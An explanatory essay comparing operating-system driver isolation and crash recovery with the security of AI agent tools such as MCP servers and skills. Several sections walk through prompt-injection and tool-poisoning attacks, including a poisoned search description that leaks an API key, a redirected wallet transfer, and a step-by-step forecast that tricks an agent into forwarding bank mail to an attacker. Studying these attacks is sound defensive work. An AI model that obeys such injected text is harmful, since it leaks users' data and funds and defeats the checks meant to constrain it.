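# What operating-system driver isolation and crash telemetry teach about securing AI agent tools

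## Drivers, agent tools and how the two compare

An operating system runs a computer's programs and shares memory, files and devices among them. Its core, the kernel, runs with full privilege and controls the rest of the machine. A device driver is code that lets the operating system use a particular device, such as a printer or a graphics card. The device's maker usually writes the driver, which often runs inside the kernel. Operating-system vendors have therefore spent decades running other people's code in the most sensitive part of their product. They learned to isolate drivers, check driver code before release, sign it, and collect reports automatically when it failed, as Microsoft does through Windows Error Reporting.

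Developers of AI agents now face a related problem. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal, with tools for tasks such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. Third parties write many of these tools, and nobody can test them all. The driver practices look like an obvious place to start. However, the model reads a tool's description, which influences what it does next, whereas a kernel never reads a driver's documentation. This difference affects almost every other part of the comparison.

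### How a driver can stop a machine

A processor runs code in at least two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the hardware confines each program to the memory that the kernel has given it. Kernel mode lifts that restriction. The difference matters when a pointer, which is a variable that holds a memory address, holds the wrong address. A small mistake, such as failing to check a value from a device, can cause this.

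When a program in user mode tries to write to memory outside its own, the processor blocks the write and raises an exception. The kernel then ends that program, and the rest of the machine keeps running. A driver in kernel mode shares the kernel's address space, so the same write can go through. It might overwrite the list of running processes or a block of data on its way to the disk, and the effects might appear minutes later in unrelated code. If no memory is mapped at the address, the processor does raise an exception, but the kernel's data may already be corrupted. Windows then halts the whole machine, because a crash does less harm than corrupted data.

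*Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2005) describes Nooks, a system that isolates drivers inside the Linux kernel. The paper cites figures showing that Windows XP desktops ran over 35,000 different drivers in over 120,000 versions, and that drivers caused 85% of recently reported XP failures. In Linux, coding errors were seven times as frequent in drivers as in the rest of the kernel.

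The 85% figure alone would not show that drivers were badly written, because there was a lot of driver code (drivers and other extensions made up over 70% of the Linux kernel). The Linux comparison is a rate, so it does point to lower quality. Swift and colleagues' explanation was that many driver writers knew much less about kernel programming than the people who had built the kernel. Vendors also could not identify every driver in use, let alone test all the combinations. These figures are from the early 2000s and do not describe current versions of Windows or Linux.

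### How an agent calls a tool

A language model on its own only produces text. The agent runtime is the ordinary program around the model that assembles its input and carries out its tool calls. A tool is a function with a name, a description and typed arguments that the agent can ask the runtime to call. Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the application that contains the agent opens a separate connection to each server. A local server runs as its own process on the user's machine, while a remote server runs on its provider's machines and communicates over HTTP.

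The weather example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, is simple enough to follow from start to finish:

1. The runtime sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns a record for each of its tools. Here the record contains the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and a schema with one required text argument, `location`.
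2. The runtime pools the records from all connected servers and places them in the model context, which is all the text the model reads at a given step. The context also holds the runtime's own instructions, the user's request and the earlier conversation.
3. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model produces structured output that names `get_weather` and gives "New York" as the location.
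4. The runtime parses this output and sends a `tools/call` request to the server. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result, in this case a few lines of text that report 72°F and partly cloudy skies.
6. The runtime appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The model either requests another tool or writes its answer.

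Third-party text therefore enters the context as a description before the tool is called and as a result afterwards. Error messages enter the same way as results. If the model asks a booking tool for a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation of the problem, which the runtime should pass to the model so that it can try again.

A server can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a flag that marks it as read-only or destructive. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project called these flags hints that are not guaranteed to describe the tool's behaviour faithfully. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no annotations on 58.8% of the tools offered by a random sample of working servers.

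Agents also use skills, which are installable packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what an agent can do. The Agent Skills standard describes them as portable folders that agents load on demand, in stages. In Anthropic's version, the name and description of every installed skill enter the model's context at startup, and the model reads the full instructions only for skills it selects as relevant to the task. An installed skill therefore adds some text to every session, even if the agent never uses it.

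### How many tools there are

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports the largest count of MCP tools so far. It traces 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces to 124,267 distinct projects. The study extracted 1,328,233 tools, about twelve per project, from the source code of the 110,482 projects in the seven most common programming languages.

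The official MCP registry is smaller, but it keeps a version history, which allows a rough comparison with the XP drivers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in 72,606 versions in August 2026, or about 3.4 versions per server, nearly the same as for XP drivers. Afsar recorded 16,548 servers in the registry on July 14 and 24,135 on August 22, an increase of about 195 a day.

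The comparison is limited because the XP figure covers drivers on people's desktops, while the registry lists whatever authors have published, including many servers that do not run. Afsar randomly selected 400 of the registry's servers that run locally and come from npm, the main JavaScript package repository, and tried to start each once without credentials. Of these, 195 (48.8%) responded properly, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and 2 were no longer available. Some of the failures might have worked on a second attempt. Kraishan also points out that the registry's version records do not include tool definitions, so they cannot show when an author rewrites the description that the model reads.

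Skills are even more numerous. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the SkillsMP platform indexes over 4 million skill files, while SkillNet has over 500,000 and the ClawHub marketplace over 85,000. The same skill can appear in several catalogues, so these figures can't be added together to get a total. Usage is harder to measure than supply. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, but downloads reflect developer activity more than the number of people using the tools.

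### Two ways to draw the comparison

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a deployed agent as an operating system. A tool call corresponds to a system call, the fixed interface through which a program asks the kernel for a service. An MCP server corresponds to a device driver because it adds new calls. The title refers to ring 0, the most privileged processor mode. In their account, whatever the model outputs runs by default with the user's full authority, whether the model is following the user, a tool result or a downloaded skill.

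The other approach starts from the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that the model resembles an untrusted user of an operating system. In this analogy, the runtime is the kernel, tools are system calls, and skills are programs.

| Part of the agent | Li and colleagues | Pirch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Processor | Untrusted user |
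| Model context | Part of the processor | Memory |
| Agent runtime | Core of the operating system | Kernel |
| Tool call | System call | System call |
| MCP server | Device driver | No separate entry |
| Skill | Installable package | Program |

Kraishan notes that the code behind a registry name runs with the user's credentials, network position and files, even though the user knows little about its author. XP users faced a similar situation with third-party drivers, so the driver remedies are worth considering one by one.

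The comparison with drivers also suggests that a memory bug in a tool could crash the whole system, a danger that is mostly absent. A local MCP server runs as a separate process in user mode, so a bad pointer in it crashes the server but not the runtime or the kernel. Tool developers therefore already have the memory isolation that driver researchers had to build. Isolation on the user's machine doesn't protect against faults in servers that run remotely. In Afsar's August count, 49.7% of registered servers were available only remotely, and 43.6% only as local packages.

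Drivers and agent tools also differ in how the order of calls is decided. Kernel programmers write the code that determines when the kernel calls a driver, whereas the model picks the next tool at run time based on text. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional program analysis cannot find the connection between two tools that a model uses in sequence, because neither tool calls the other in the source code.

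Pirch and colleagues' mapping handles the model better. An operating system should protect the rest of the machine even when a user falls for a phishing email or installs a malicious program. By the same reasoning, a runtime should enforce its rules even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. This moves protection out of the model's instructions and into ordinary code, which developers can test. None of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked fully met this standard.

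Their mapping fits third-party code less well. Kernel developers write the system calls, which an ordinary program cannot replace. Outsiders write many tools, and Pirch and colleagues warn that a malicious skill can swap a trusted tool for another implementation. Calling a tool a "system call" can therefore make it sound more trustworthy than it is. Skills are not quite programs either, because they consist mostly of advice to the model, and the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, task and model. An operating system also gives each process its own memory, while the results of all tools typically share one context.

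The mapping also makes the human's position less clear. The user of an operating system is normally the person whose files and accounts are at stake, but in an agent the model takes over the user's role while the accounts still belong to the person. If the model sends an email because it followed instructions in a stranger's text, the email will pass any check limited to whether the account may send email.

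To measure how far the resemblance goes, Li and colleagues looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. They found that 11 had a counterpart with essentially the same behaviour and 65 had none. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent could bypass by another path. The remaining 14 behaved differently enough that the usual reasoning no longer applied. Agents mostly had familiar functions such as reading files but mostly lacked protections such as quotas and privilege separation. The exact proportions are uncertain because 84 of the verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, without an experiment or a published measurement.

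They also cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had earlier compared the model to the kernel and tools to peripherals. The model has thus been compared to a kernel, a processor and a user. None of these fits perfectly, probably because no part of an operating system reads untrusted text and decides from it what to run next. In practice, the two main mappings can be used together, since the driver is a reasonable guide to the code behind a tool and the untrusted user to the model that calls it.

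### Mistakes, abuse and three ways to cause harm

Swift and colleagues built Nooks on the principle "Design for mistakes, not abuse". They assumed driver authors meant well but made errors, and accepted that malicious kernel code could easily get around their protection. The assumption was sensible for hardware companies that wanted their devices to work.

Accidental faults and deliberate attacks call for different defences. If most crashes come from a few common errors, then defending against those errors removes most of the crashes, and developers can count crash reports to decide which error to fix first. But an attacker looks for whatever the defence has missed, so a protection that stops nearly every accidental fault may do little against a deliberate attack.

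Agent tools need protection against both. Zha and colleagues study flaws in servers whose developers mean no harm. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies servers under an attacker's control, including ones that turn malicious in an update after people have come to trust them. A benign tool that works correctly can also deliver an attacker's text, for instance when it fetches a web page, and a model may follow that text as if it were an instruction. This is known as prompt injection, and it has no close parallel among drivers. A network driver delivers hostile data to the kernel too, but the kernel does not treat that data as instructions.

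A tool can cause harm in three ways: through the machine it runs on (host access), the accounts it is allowed to use (delegated authority), and the text it gives the model (model input).

Zha and colleagues give an example of harm through host access. A server offers one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool rejects dangerous commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, but doesn't check the contents of files that a command runs. An attacker can use the first tool to write a script that contains `rm` and the second to run it, deleting the user's files even though both tools work as their authors intended.

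With delegated authority, the damage can occur far from the user's machine. Song and colleagues describe a user who has connected an agent to a cryptocurrency wallet and to a second, malicious server, whose description contains an instruction to redirect all transfers to a different address. The wallet tool is genuine, and it sends the money with authority the user gave it. Restricting the wallet tool's access to the machine would not help, because the tool has to make transfers to be useful.

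Their example of harm through model input is a tool poisoning attack in which a search tool's description contains a hidden instruction. The instruction tells the model to read an API key, a secret string that works like a password for an online service, and include it in the search request. The user sees only a simplified description and approves the call. The server then receives the key as an ordinary argument.

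These routes often combine. The wallet attack begins with model input and does its damage through delegated authority. The kind of isolation that protects a kernel from its drivers directly restricts only host access. Even in a sealed container with no access to the user's files, the poisoned search server would still get the key, because the runtime would send it.

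## Fault-injection experiments on isolated drivers

Swift and colleagues measured how well Nooks protects the kernel from faulty drivers by using fault injection, which means inserting errors into working code and observing what happens to the rest of the system. Nooks left drivers inside the kernel and prevented almost every crash, but it could not stop malicious code. Windows, macOS and the research system MINIX 3 went further and ran drivers in user mode. Hardware makers also added a unit that limits the memory a device can reach.

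### How Nooks contains a driver

Nooks is a layer of about 22,000 lines of code between the Linux kernel and its extensions (drivers and other optional code inside the kernel). Swift and colleagues wanted it to work with existing drivers. Seven of the eight extensions they isolated ran unchanged, and the other needed changes to 13 lines.

Each extension in Nooks runs in its own protection domain with a separate page table, which the processor uses to translate memory addresses and check whether code may read or write at each one. An extension can read all kernel memory but can write only to its own heap and stacks, and to the buffers and device registers it is using. If a driver with a bad pointer tries to overwrite the list of running processes, the processor raises an exception and the list stays intact.

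Drivers also have legitimate reasons to change kernel data. Nooks allows for this with wrappers, small functions that take the place of the real ones whenever the kernel and an extension call each other. A call from the kernel to a driver works like this:

1. The kernel calls a driver function and reaches the wrapper instead.
2. The wrapper copies the kernel objects that the driver needs to change into the driver's own memory. An object tracker records which copy belongs to which original.
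3. Nooks saves the caller's state, switches to the driver's page table and stack, and runs the driver function.
4. The driver changes its copies.
5. Nooks switches back to the kernel's page table, and the wrapper copies the changes into the originals.

When a driver calls the kernel, the wrapper checks the arguments as far as it can before the kernel acts on them. Copying every network packet would be slow, so Nooks gives the driver temporary access to the memory that holds packets and disk blocks. The researchers wrote the main part of each wrapper by hand, because that part depends on what the wrapped function does with its arguments. The 248 wrappers made up over half of the Nooks code, although similar drivers could share many of them.

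The object tracker's records also make recovery possible. Nooks starts recovery when the processor raises an exception in a driver, and can also start it when a driver passes invalid arguments or uses too many resources. It first disables the device's interrupts, the signals that tell the processor to respond to the device. It then stops the driver's tasks, releases the kernel objects the driver held, unloads the driver and loads a fresh copy. Nooks keeps some memory, such as packet buffers, reserved until the new copy has started, because the device might still be writing to it.

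Restarting a driver helps only if the same fault does not recur immediately. Swift and colleagues assumed that most driver faults are transient, because drivers usually work again after a reboot.

### The same errors with and without protection

The extensions tested in the main experiment were a sound-card driver, two network drivers, the VFAT file system and kHTTPd, a Web server that runs inside the kernel. In each trial, an automatic tool inserted five random errors into one extension's machine code. A test program then used the extension, for instance by playing an MP3 file or compiling software. Six of the eight error types imitated common programming mistakes, such as a miscalculated pointer or an inverted loop condition. The other two flipped a random bit or deleted a random instruction.

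The researchers ran 400 trials on each extension, 50 for each error type, with Nooks's protection off. They then repeated the trials with the same errors and the protection on. Both runs used the same kernel binary, so Nooks is the likely cause of any difference in outcome.

| Outcome in 2,000 trials | Without Nooks | With Nooks |
|---|---|---|
| System crash | 317 | 4 |
| Non-fatal extension failure | 512 | 212 |

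Nooks eliminated 99% of the crashes. In the remaining four, the system deadlocked, with tasks waiting for each other forever. Nooks also reduced non-fatal failures by 59%. In these, the machine keeps running but the extension stops working, as when a network card no longer sends packets. If no trial was counted as both a crash and a non-fatal failure, total failures fell from 829 to 216. That 74% reduction is closer to what a user would experience than the 99%.

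The number of crashes without protection depends partly on the operating system. Linux halted if an exception occurred while the kernel was handling an interrupt, but ended only the running program if the kernel was working on that program's behalf. The sound driver and the file system ran mostly on behalf of programs, so they crashed Linux less often than the network drivers did. Windows XP halted in both cases, so the same errors would have caused more crashes there.

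The errors were artificial, and the tool injected equal numbers of each type, although some mistakes are much more common than others in real drivers. Swift and colleagues also inserted about ten bugs by hand, modelled on the most common fixes to Linux code, and Nooks recovered from all of them. That is too few bugs to establish a recovery rate, but the result suggests that the protection also works on realistic mistakes. Nooks exposed existing bugs too. One network driver freed a buffer during startup if it failed to find its card, and later wrote zeros to that buffer. Nooks caught the error because it had made the freed memory read-only. The experiments did not include any graphics drivers.

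### What isolation costs

Swift and colleagues measured speed separately, with one extension isolated at a time. The slowdown depended mainly on how often the processor had to switch between the kernel and the extension and how busy it already was.

| Task | Isolated extension | Switches per second | Speed relative to native | Processor use without and with Nooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play an MP3 file | Sound driver | 150 | 100% | 4.8%, 4.6% |
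| Serve complex Web pages | Network driver | 1,960 | 97% | 90.5%, 92.6% |
| Receive data | Network driver | 10,961 | 97% | 39.7%, 57.8% |
| Compile the Linux kernel | File system | 26,979 | 89% | 88.7%, 88.1% |
| Send data | Network driver | 58,373 | 97% | 38.8%, 81.8% |
| Serve simple Web pages | Web server in the kernel | 61,183 | 44% | 96.6%, 96.8% |

Sending data required almost as many switches as serving simple pages but slowed by only 3%, because the processor had spare capacity. The Web server was already using nearly the whole processor, so every switch took time away from serving pages.

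Switching was slow partly because each change of page table emptied the processor's cache of recent address translations. In the compilation test, time spent in the kernel rose from 39 to 111 seconds. Of the additional 72 seconds, Nooks's own code took 46, and more than half of that was for switching. The rest came from existing code running more slowly. When the researchers built a version that didn't change page tables, the time in Nooks's own code halved to 23 seconds.

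Agent tools resemble the sound driver more than the Web server. Before each tool call, the model has to produce a request, which takes far longer than switching between processes, so speed is a weak argument for running a tool without isolation.

### What the 99% figure leaves out

The 99% refers only to crashes, and a driver can fail in other ways. A driver that returns a network packet one byte short breaks no memory rule, so Nooks cannot detect the error. Nooks also usually cannot detect a driver that cuts off the network by writing a wrong value to its device. Swift and colleagues suggested adding a program that detects and restarts extensions that stop responding, which would catch a dead network card but not incorrect output. The same limit applies to agent tools, since a false but well-formed result raises no exception and the model may act on it.

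Nooks doesn't prevent infinite loops inside an extension. *Tolerating Hardware Device Failures in Software*, by Kadav, Renzelmann and Swift, shows such a loop in a later version of one of the network drivers that Nooks had isolated. The driver waits for the device to return a certain value, so it waits forever if the hardware fails and never returns that value. The researchers' analysis tool, Carburizer, flagged 992 places in Linux drivers where faulty hardware could cause a crash or a hang, and they estimated that about 919 were real bugs. The Nooks experiment altered the drivers' code but not the data from their devices, so it did not directly test this kind of failure.

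The figure also doesn't measure protection against deliberate attacks. Extensions in Nooks run with the same processor privilege as the kernel, so a malicious driver can load its own page table and write anywhere in memory. An accidental error is very unlikely to do this. Swift and colleagues accepted this gap because they designed Nooks for "mistakes, not abuse", and because running extensions in kernel mode kept existing drivers compatible.

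### When a restart damages data

An audio driver can restart without lasting harm because little depends on its earlier state, but a file system manages data that has to survive a restart. When Nooks recovered the VFAT file system, files or directories on the disk were lost or corrupt in 90% of cases. These cases can still count towards the 99%, which measures only whether the machine kept running.

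File systems hold recent changes in memory before writing them to the disk, and an abrupt restart can interrupt the write. Swift and colleagues therefore changed Nooks's recovery procedure to write the data held in memory to the disk before releasing the file system's resources. Corruption fell from 90% of cases to 10%. They did not expect Nooks to do this automatically for every extension, because the right step depends on what the extension does.

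Agent tools often change things outside their own memory. Restarting a crashed MCP server can make the tool available again, but it cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted file.

### Drivers as ordinary processes

Running a driver in user mode removes the weakness that malicious code could exploit in Nooks, because the processor prevents user-mode code from replacing the page table. Microkernels, which predate Nooks, perform only a few basic functions in kernel mode and leave the rest, often including drivers, to separate processes that exchange messages. Swift and colleagues noted that concerns about speed had kept microkernels out of mainstream systems, and that microkernel designers had paid little attention to recovery. In Mach, an early microkernel, a service could fail without crashing the kernel, but often only a reboot could restore the service.

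MINIX 3, an operating system from Andrew Tanenbaum's group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, added driver recovery. Each driver runs as a separate user-mode process with access only to the resources it needs. Another process, the reincarnation server, monitors the drivers and restarts any that crash or stop responding. How much a user notices depends on the device. Network protocols resend lost packets, so a download may continue after its driver restarts, but a half-finished print job has no similar way to recover lost data.

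Microsoft offers hardware makers the User-Mode Driver Framework (UMDF), which dates to Windows XP. Microsoft's *Overview of the UMDF* describes a host process that runs the vendor's driver and a Microsoft kernel component, the reflector, that passes requests between applications and the host process. The driver can reach only its own process's memory and runs under a restricted account, LocalService, which according to Microsoft's *Advantages of Writing UMDF Drivers* has limited access to the user's data and to system files.

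This is stricter than the arrangement for a local MCP server, which typically runs under the user's own account. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) announced a preview that narrows this gap. By default, the Windows registry of MCP servers will list only servers that the system can contain, for example by running them under a separate agent account.

According to Microsoft's *How UMDF Handles Driver Failures*, when a driver crashes, the reflector ends every unfinished request with an error code, and Windows logs the failure and either restarts or disables the device. Microsoft's *Enabling a Debugger* gives the default limit as five restart attempts. The application has to handle the failed requests, and it may receive the errors after the device has already restarted. If a program keeps an open connection to the old copy of the device, Windows can't restart it.

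UMDF can also handle some hangs that Nooks could not. According to Microsoft's *Host Process Timeouts in UMDF*, the host process starts a timer when the reflector sends it a critical request, such as a power state change. If the driver makes no progress for 60 seconds, the reflector files an error report, ends the process and tries to restart the device.

Apple introduced its own framework, DriverKit, in 2019. In the developer presentation *System Extensions and DriverKit*, an Apple engineer explained that a kernel extension is not bound by the system's security rules, because it becomes part of the kernel that enforces them. DriverKit runs a separate process for each device and gives its driver no direct access to files or the network. Developers also need permissions from Apple, called entitlements, for the kinds of device they want to control. During the presentation, another engineer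 made a USB driver crash with a bad pointer, and the driver restarted immediately while the rest of the Mac kept running.

A malicious driver in user mode would need to find a flaw in the kernel or another way around the boundary to take over the machine. But it can still misuse its own device. A keyboard driver has to receive every keystroke, so it could also record passwords. The cryptocurrency wallet tool could likewise misuse the access it needs to work.

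### Limiting the memory a device can reach

A driver that cannot write to the kernel's memory could still make a device do so, by mistake or on purpose. Many fast devices, such as network cards, use direct memory access (DMA), in which the driver gives the device an address and the device itself reads or writes there. The processor's page tables do not apply to these accesses, and Nooks did not restrict them because x86 computers at the time generally lacked the necessary hardware.

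The necessary hardware is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and memory. It translates the address in each device's memory request using a table that the kernel controls. The kernel lists in that table only the buffers intended for a device, and the IOMMU blocks the device from the rest of memory.

This also helps against attacks that start in the device. The Linux patch *PCI/ACPI* (Maluka, 2026) adds support for a flag that marks devices whose memory access needs protection, and gives internal network devices as an example of a possible attack route. According to the Linux patch *iommu/dart*, most devices that use DMA on Apple's own chips need an IOMMU to reach main memory.

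The protection depends on how the system manages the table. Microsoft's *IOMMU DMA remapping* describes a weak point for graphics devices. While Windows moves a device to a different table, the IOMMU may translate an access incorrectly. Until the change is complete, the system relies on the driver to keep the device from using system memory.

A machine can still crash when isolation blocks a forbidden access. In the forum post *Blue Sreen with DRIVER_VERIFIER_DMA_VIOLATION (e6) of our PCIe NDIS Adapter*, a developer reported that a network card had worked for several years, but that Windows crashed at startup on new mainboards with DMA protection. The IOMMU had detected a forbidden access, and Windows halted in response.

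Another post, *DriverKit kernel crash, possible PCI bridge issue?*, concerns a driver that was already in user mode. The Mac froze and rebooted when the driver's storage controller first tried to do real work, presumably by accessing memory. The cause was unclear, and one report can't show how common such crashes are, but it suggests that a driver outside the kernel can still crash a machine through its device.

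| Boundary | Malicious driver code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nooks | Not contained | Speed, when calls are frequent and the processor is busy |
| User-mode driver | Mostly contained, apart from misuse of its own device and DMA | New or rewritten drivers, and a process switch for many requests |
| IOMMU | Contained only where it acts through the device's memory access | Managing the table, and failures with some existing hardware |

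User-mode drivers and the IOMMU work best together, because each closes a path that the other leaves open.

### Why drivers stayed in the kernel

In 2003 Swift and colleagues hoped that isolation like theirs would become standard wherever performance was not critical. Kadav and colleagues later wrote that such systems had seen only limited deployment, perhaps because they were "heavyweight". By November 2025 Microsoft had begun to reduce kernel-mode code, starting with antivirus software, but it still expected to take years to greatly reduce such code in drivers for networking, cameras, USB, printers, storage and audio.

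Speed explains only part of the delay in isolating drivers. Microsoft is keeping graphics drivers in the kernel for performance reasons, but isolating the sound driver had almost no effect on performance in the Nooks experiment, and Swift and colleagues expected the same for keyboards, mice and modems.

Another obstacle was that the user-mode frameworks lacked functions many drivers needed. In 2010 Apple told developers that drivers for PCI, the standard connection for internal expansion cards, had to be in the kernel because they responded directly to interrupts. OSR's *UMDF V2 Its KMDF Compatible* (2013) reported that Windows user-mode drivers could not use direct memory access (DMA) and that some PCI devices were impractical to support. Microsoft's *Comparing UMDF 2 Functionality to KMDF* also lists DMA as available only in the kernel. That undated page may be out of date, since Microsoft's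 *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026) mentions performance improvements for user-mode drivers of PCIe devices with DMA.

Vendors therefore had to add support for one class of device after another. DriverKit began with USB, serial, network and input devices in 2019, and Apple added PCI and SCSI storage in 2020. Apple did not deprecate the older kernel interfaces for audio and SCSI until macOS 12.3 in 2022, according to its *Deprecated Kernel Extensions and System Extension Alternatives*.

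Existing drivers also slowed the change, because a user-mode framework requires hardware makers to rewrite or adapt code that already works, whereas Nooks needed no new drivers. Apple encouraged hardware makers to switch by making kernel extensions inconvenient to install. The Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS is moving away from kernel extensions* (2024) explains that on a Mac with Apple's own chips, the user has to start in recovery mode, lower the security setting, allow third-party extensions, restart, approve the new extension and restart again.

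Even so, the old drivers are still in use. MacRumors' *Apple Updates Platform Security Guide* (2021) quotes Apple's plan to end support for kernel extensions on future Macs with Apple chips, but Apple's *System extensions in macOS* still explains how to load them. Audio equipment maker Antelope Audio was aiming for the first test versions of its DriverKit driver in the second half of 2026, seven years after Apple introduced the framework.

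Microsoft also plans to keep supporting third-party kernel drivers where it has no replacement, with extra safeguards such as driver isolation and the IOMMU. It describes the IOMMU as a way to prevent "accidental" access to kernel memory, which is close to Swift and colleagues' aim for Nooks.

Agent tool developers can avoid part of this long migration because local MCP servers already run as separate processes. But restricting those servers' access to files and the network could still break tools people rely on, much as moving drivers out of the kernel required hardware makers to change drivers that already worked.

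## Why text from a tool is harder to contain than code

Driver isolation works because the kernel runs fixed code and does not treat the data a driver returns as instructions. But an AI agent's model chooses its next step based on the text it reads, including text from isolated tools.

### Instructions and data in the same context

Ordinary computers once had a similar weakness. They keep code and data in the same memory, so an attacker who wrote data into a program's memory could sometimes get the processor to run it. Pirch and colleagues explain that operating systems responded with Data Execution Prevention, which allows an area of memory to hold either data that programs can change or instructions that the processor can run, so the processor won't run an attacker's data even if it reaches memory.

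The runtime can mark a passage in a model's context as a tool result, but nothing forces the model to treat the passage only as data. Pirch and colleagues describe the research on prompt injection as an attempt to build Data Execution Prevention for models, and they conclude that the existing defences are not a robust boundary.

The boundary is also harder to define. There is rarely a good reason for a processor to run a network packet as code, but a model often should act on what a tool returns. For example, the booking tool's error message about a past departure date helps only if the model changes the date. A user might also ask an agent to pay the bill in an attached file, which requires following the file's instructions about the amount and the account. A rule to ignore all instructions in tool results would break both tasks. A looser rule would leave the model to judge which instructions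 are legitimate, and attackers try to influence that judgement.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there collected statistics on how customers used a programming language. To save them, Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

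The permission check worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. With capabilities, the customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name. Customers would have no ticket for the billing file, so they could not give one to the compiler.

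Li and colleagues classify prompt injection as a confused deputy attack, because untrusted text leads a process to misuse the user's authority. The classification fits well, but the remedy of using tickets only partly applies. The compiler's fixed code would always have used the customer's ticket for debugging output and Tymshare's ticket for statistics. When a model holds tickets for several tools, everything in its context can affect which one it uses, including the attacker's text.

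Tickets therefore help only if something outside the model also tracks whose text led to a request. Rajani, Garg and Rezk studied this link for ordinary programs in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted operations.

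### Checks outside the model

The standard account of where to put a security check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The study describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

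Anderson used these requirements to explain why commercial systems of the time were insecure. One such system, GCOS III, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check, and most of it ran with the limits on memory access switched off. Its designers, like those of other commercial systems, treated violations as accidents, much as the Nooks researchers later assumed driver authors meant well.

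A line in an agent's instructions such as "never send private mail to strangers" meets none of the three requirements. Li and colleagues point out that the rule sits in the same input as the text it should control, which means the text can override it. Ordinary code that intercepts tool calls can be tamper-proof and always invoked, but only on the paths it covers. In their tests, an agent could use the shell to write a file after the file tool had blocked the write. A second model that reviews the agent's actions is a weaker check, because it reads text that the agent controls.

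The reference monitor concept specifies where the check belongs but not what it should forbid. An entry in Anderson's list might let the agent send email, which would allow emails to an attacker as well as to a colleague.

Least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the access it needs, limits what each tool can reach. Pirch and colleagues give the example that a weather skill should not need access to private email. But the agent still holds the combined privileges of all its tools, and text from any one of them can influence how the model uses the others.

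Developers can also apply the principle to each task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter that asks a model to remove unneeded tools before the agent starts. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks hidden in the data. The filter reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20, but it could not remove a tool that the task required.

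### A weather forecast that leaks private mail

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up tomorrow's weather in New York and email the forecast to a colleague, Ana. The weather server runs in a sandbox with no access to files and can connect only to its forecast service. A separate mail tool can search, read and send the user's mail. An attacker controls the text of the forecast, either as the server's author or by tampering with the data it fetches. The attack could then go as follows:

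1. The model requests the forecast, and the runtime calls the weather server.
2. The server returns the temperature, followed by a sentence claiming that the agent must first forward the latest message from the user's bank to a certain address.
3. The runtime adds this text to the model context.
4. The model takes the sentence for part of the task and uses the mail tool to read the bank's message.
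5. The model uses the mail tool again to send the message to the attacker.
6. The model emails the forecast to Ana and tells the user that the task is done.

| Protection | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the weather server | 2 | Holds: the server opens no files and contacts only its forecast service |
| Separation of instructions from data | 3 | Missing: the forecast and the user's request share one context |
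| Least privilege for each tool | 4 and 5 | Holds for the weather server, but the task needs the mail tool |
| Access check on the mail tool | 4 and 5 | Runs, and allows both calls because the agent may read and send mail |
| Approval by the user | 5 | Works only if the user notices the wrong address |

A tighter sandbox around the weather server would make no difference, since the server has to return text to be useful. Sandboxing the mail tool doesn't solve the problem either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still leak sensitive data in a plausible-looking email.

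A rule that lets the agent write only to people the user has named would block step 5. The attacker could still get the agent to send the bank's message to Ana, so the runtime also needs a rule about which data may go to whom. To apply such rules, it has to track where the data and the request came from.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. One chooses the actions but never sees untrusted text, and the other processes that text but cannot call tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the parts. For the weather task they would work like this:

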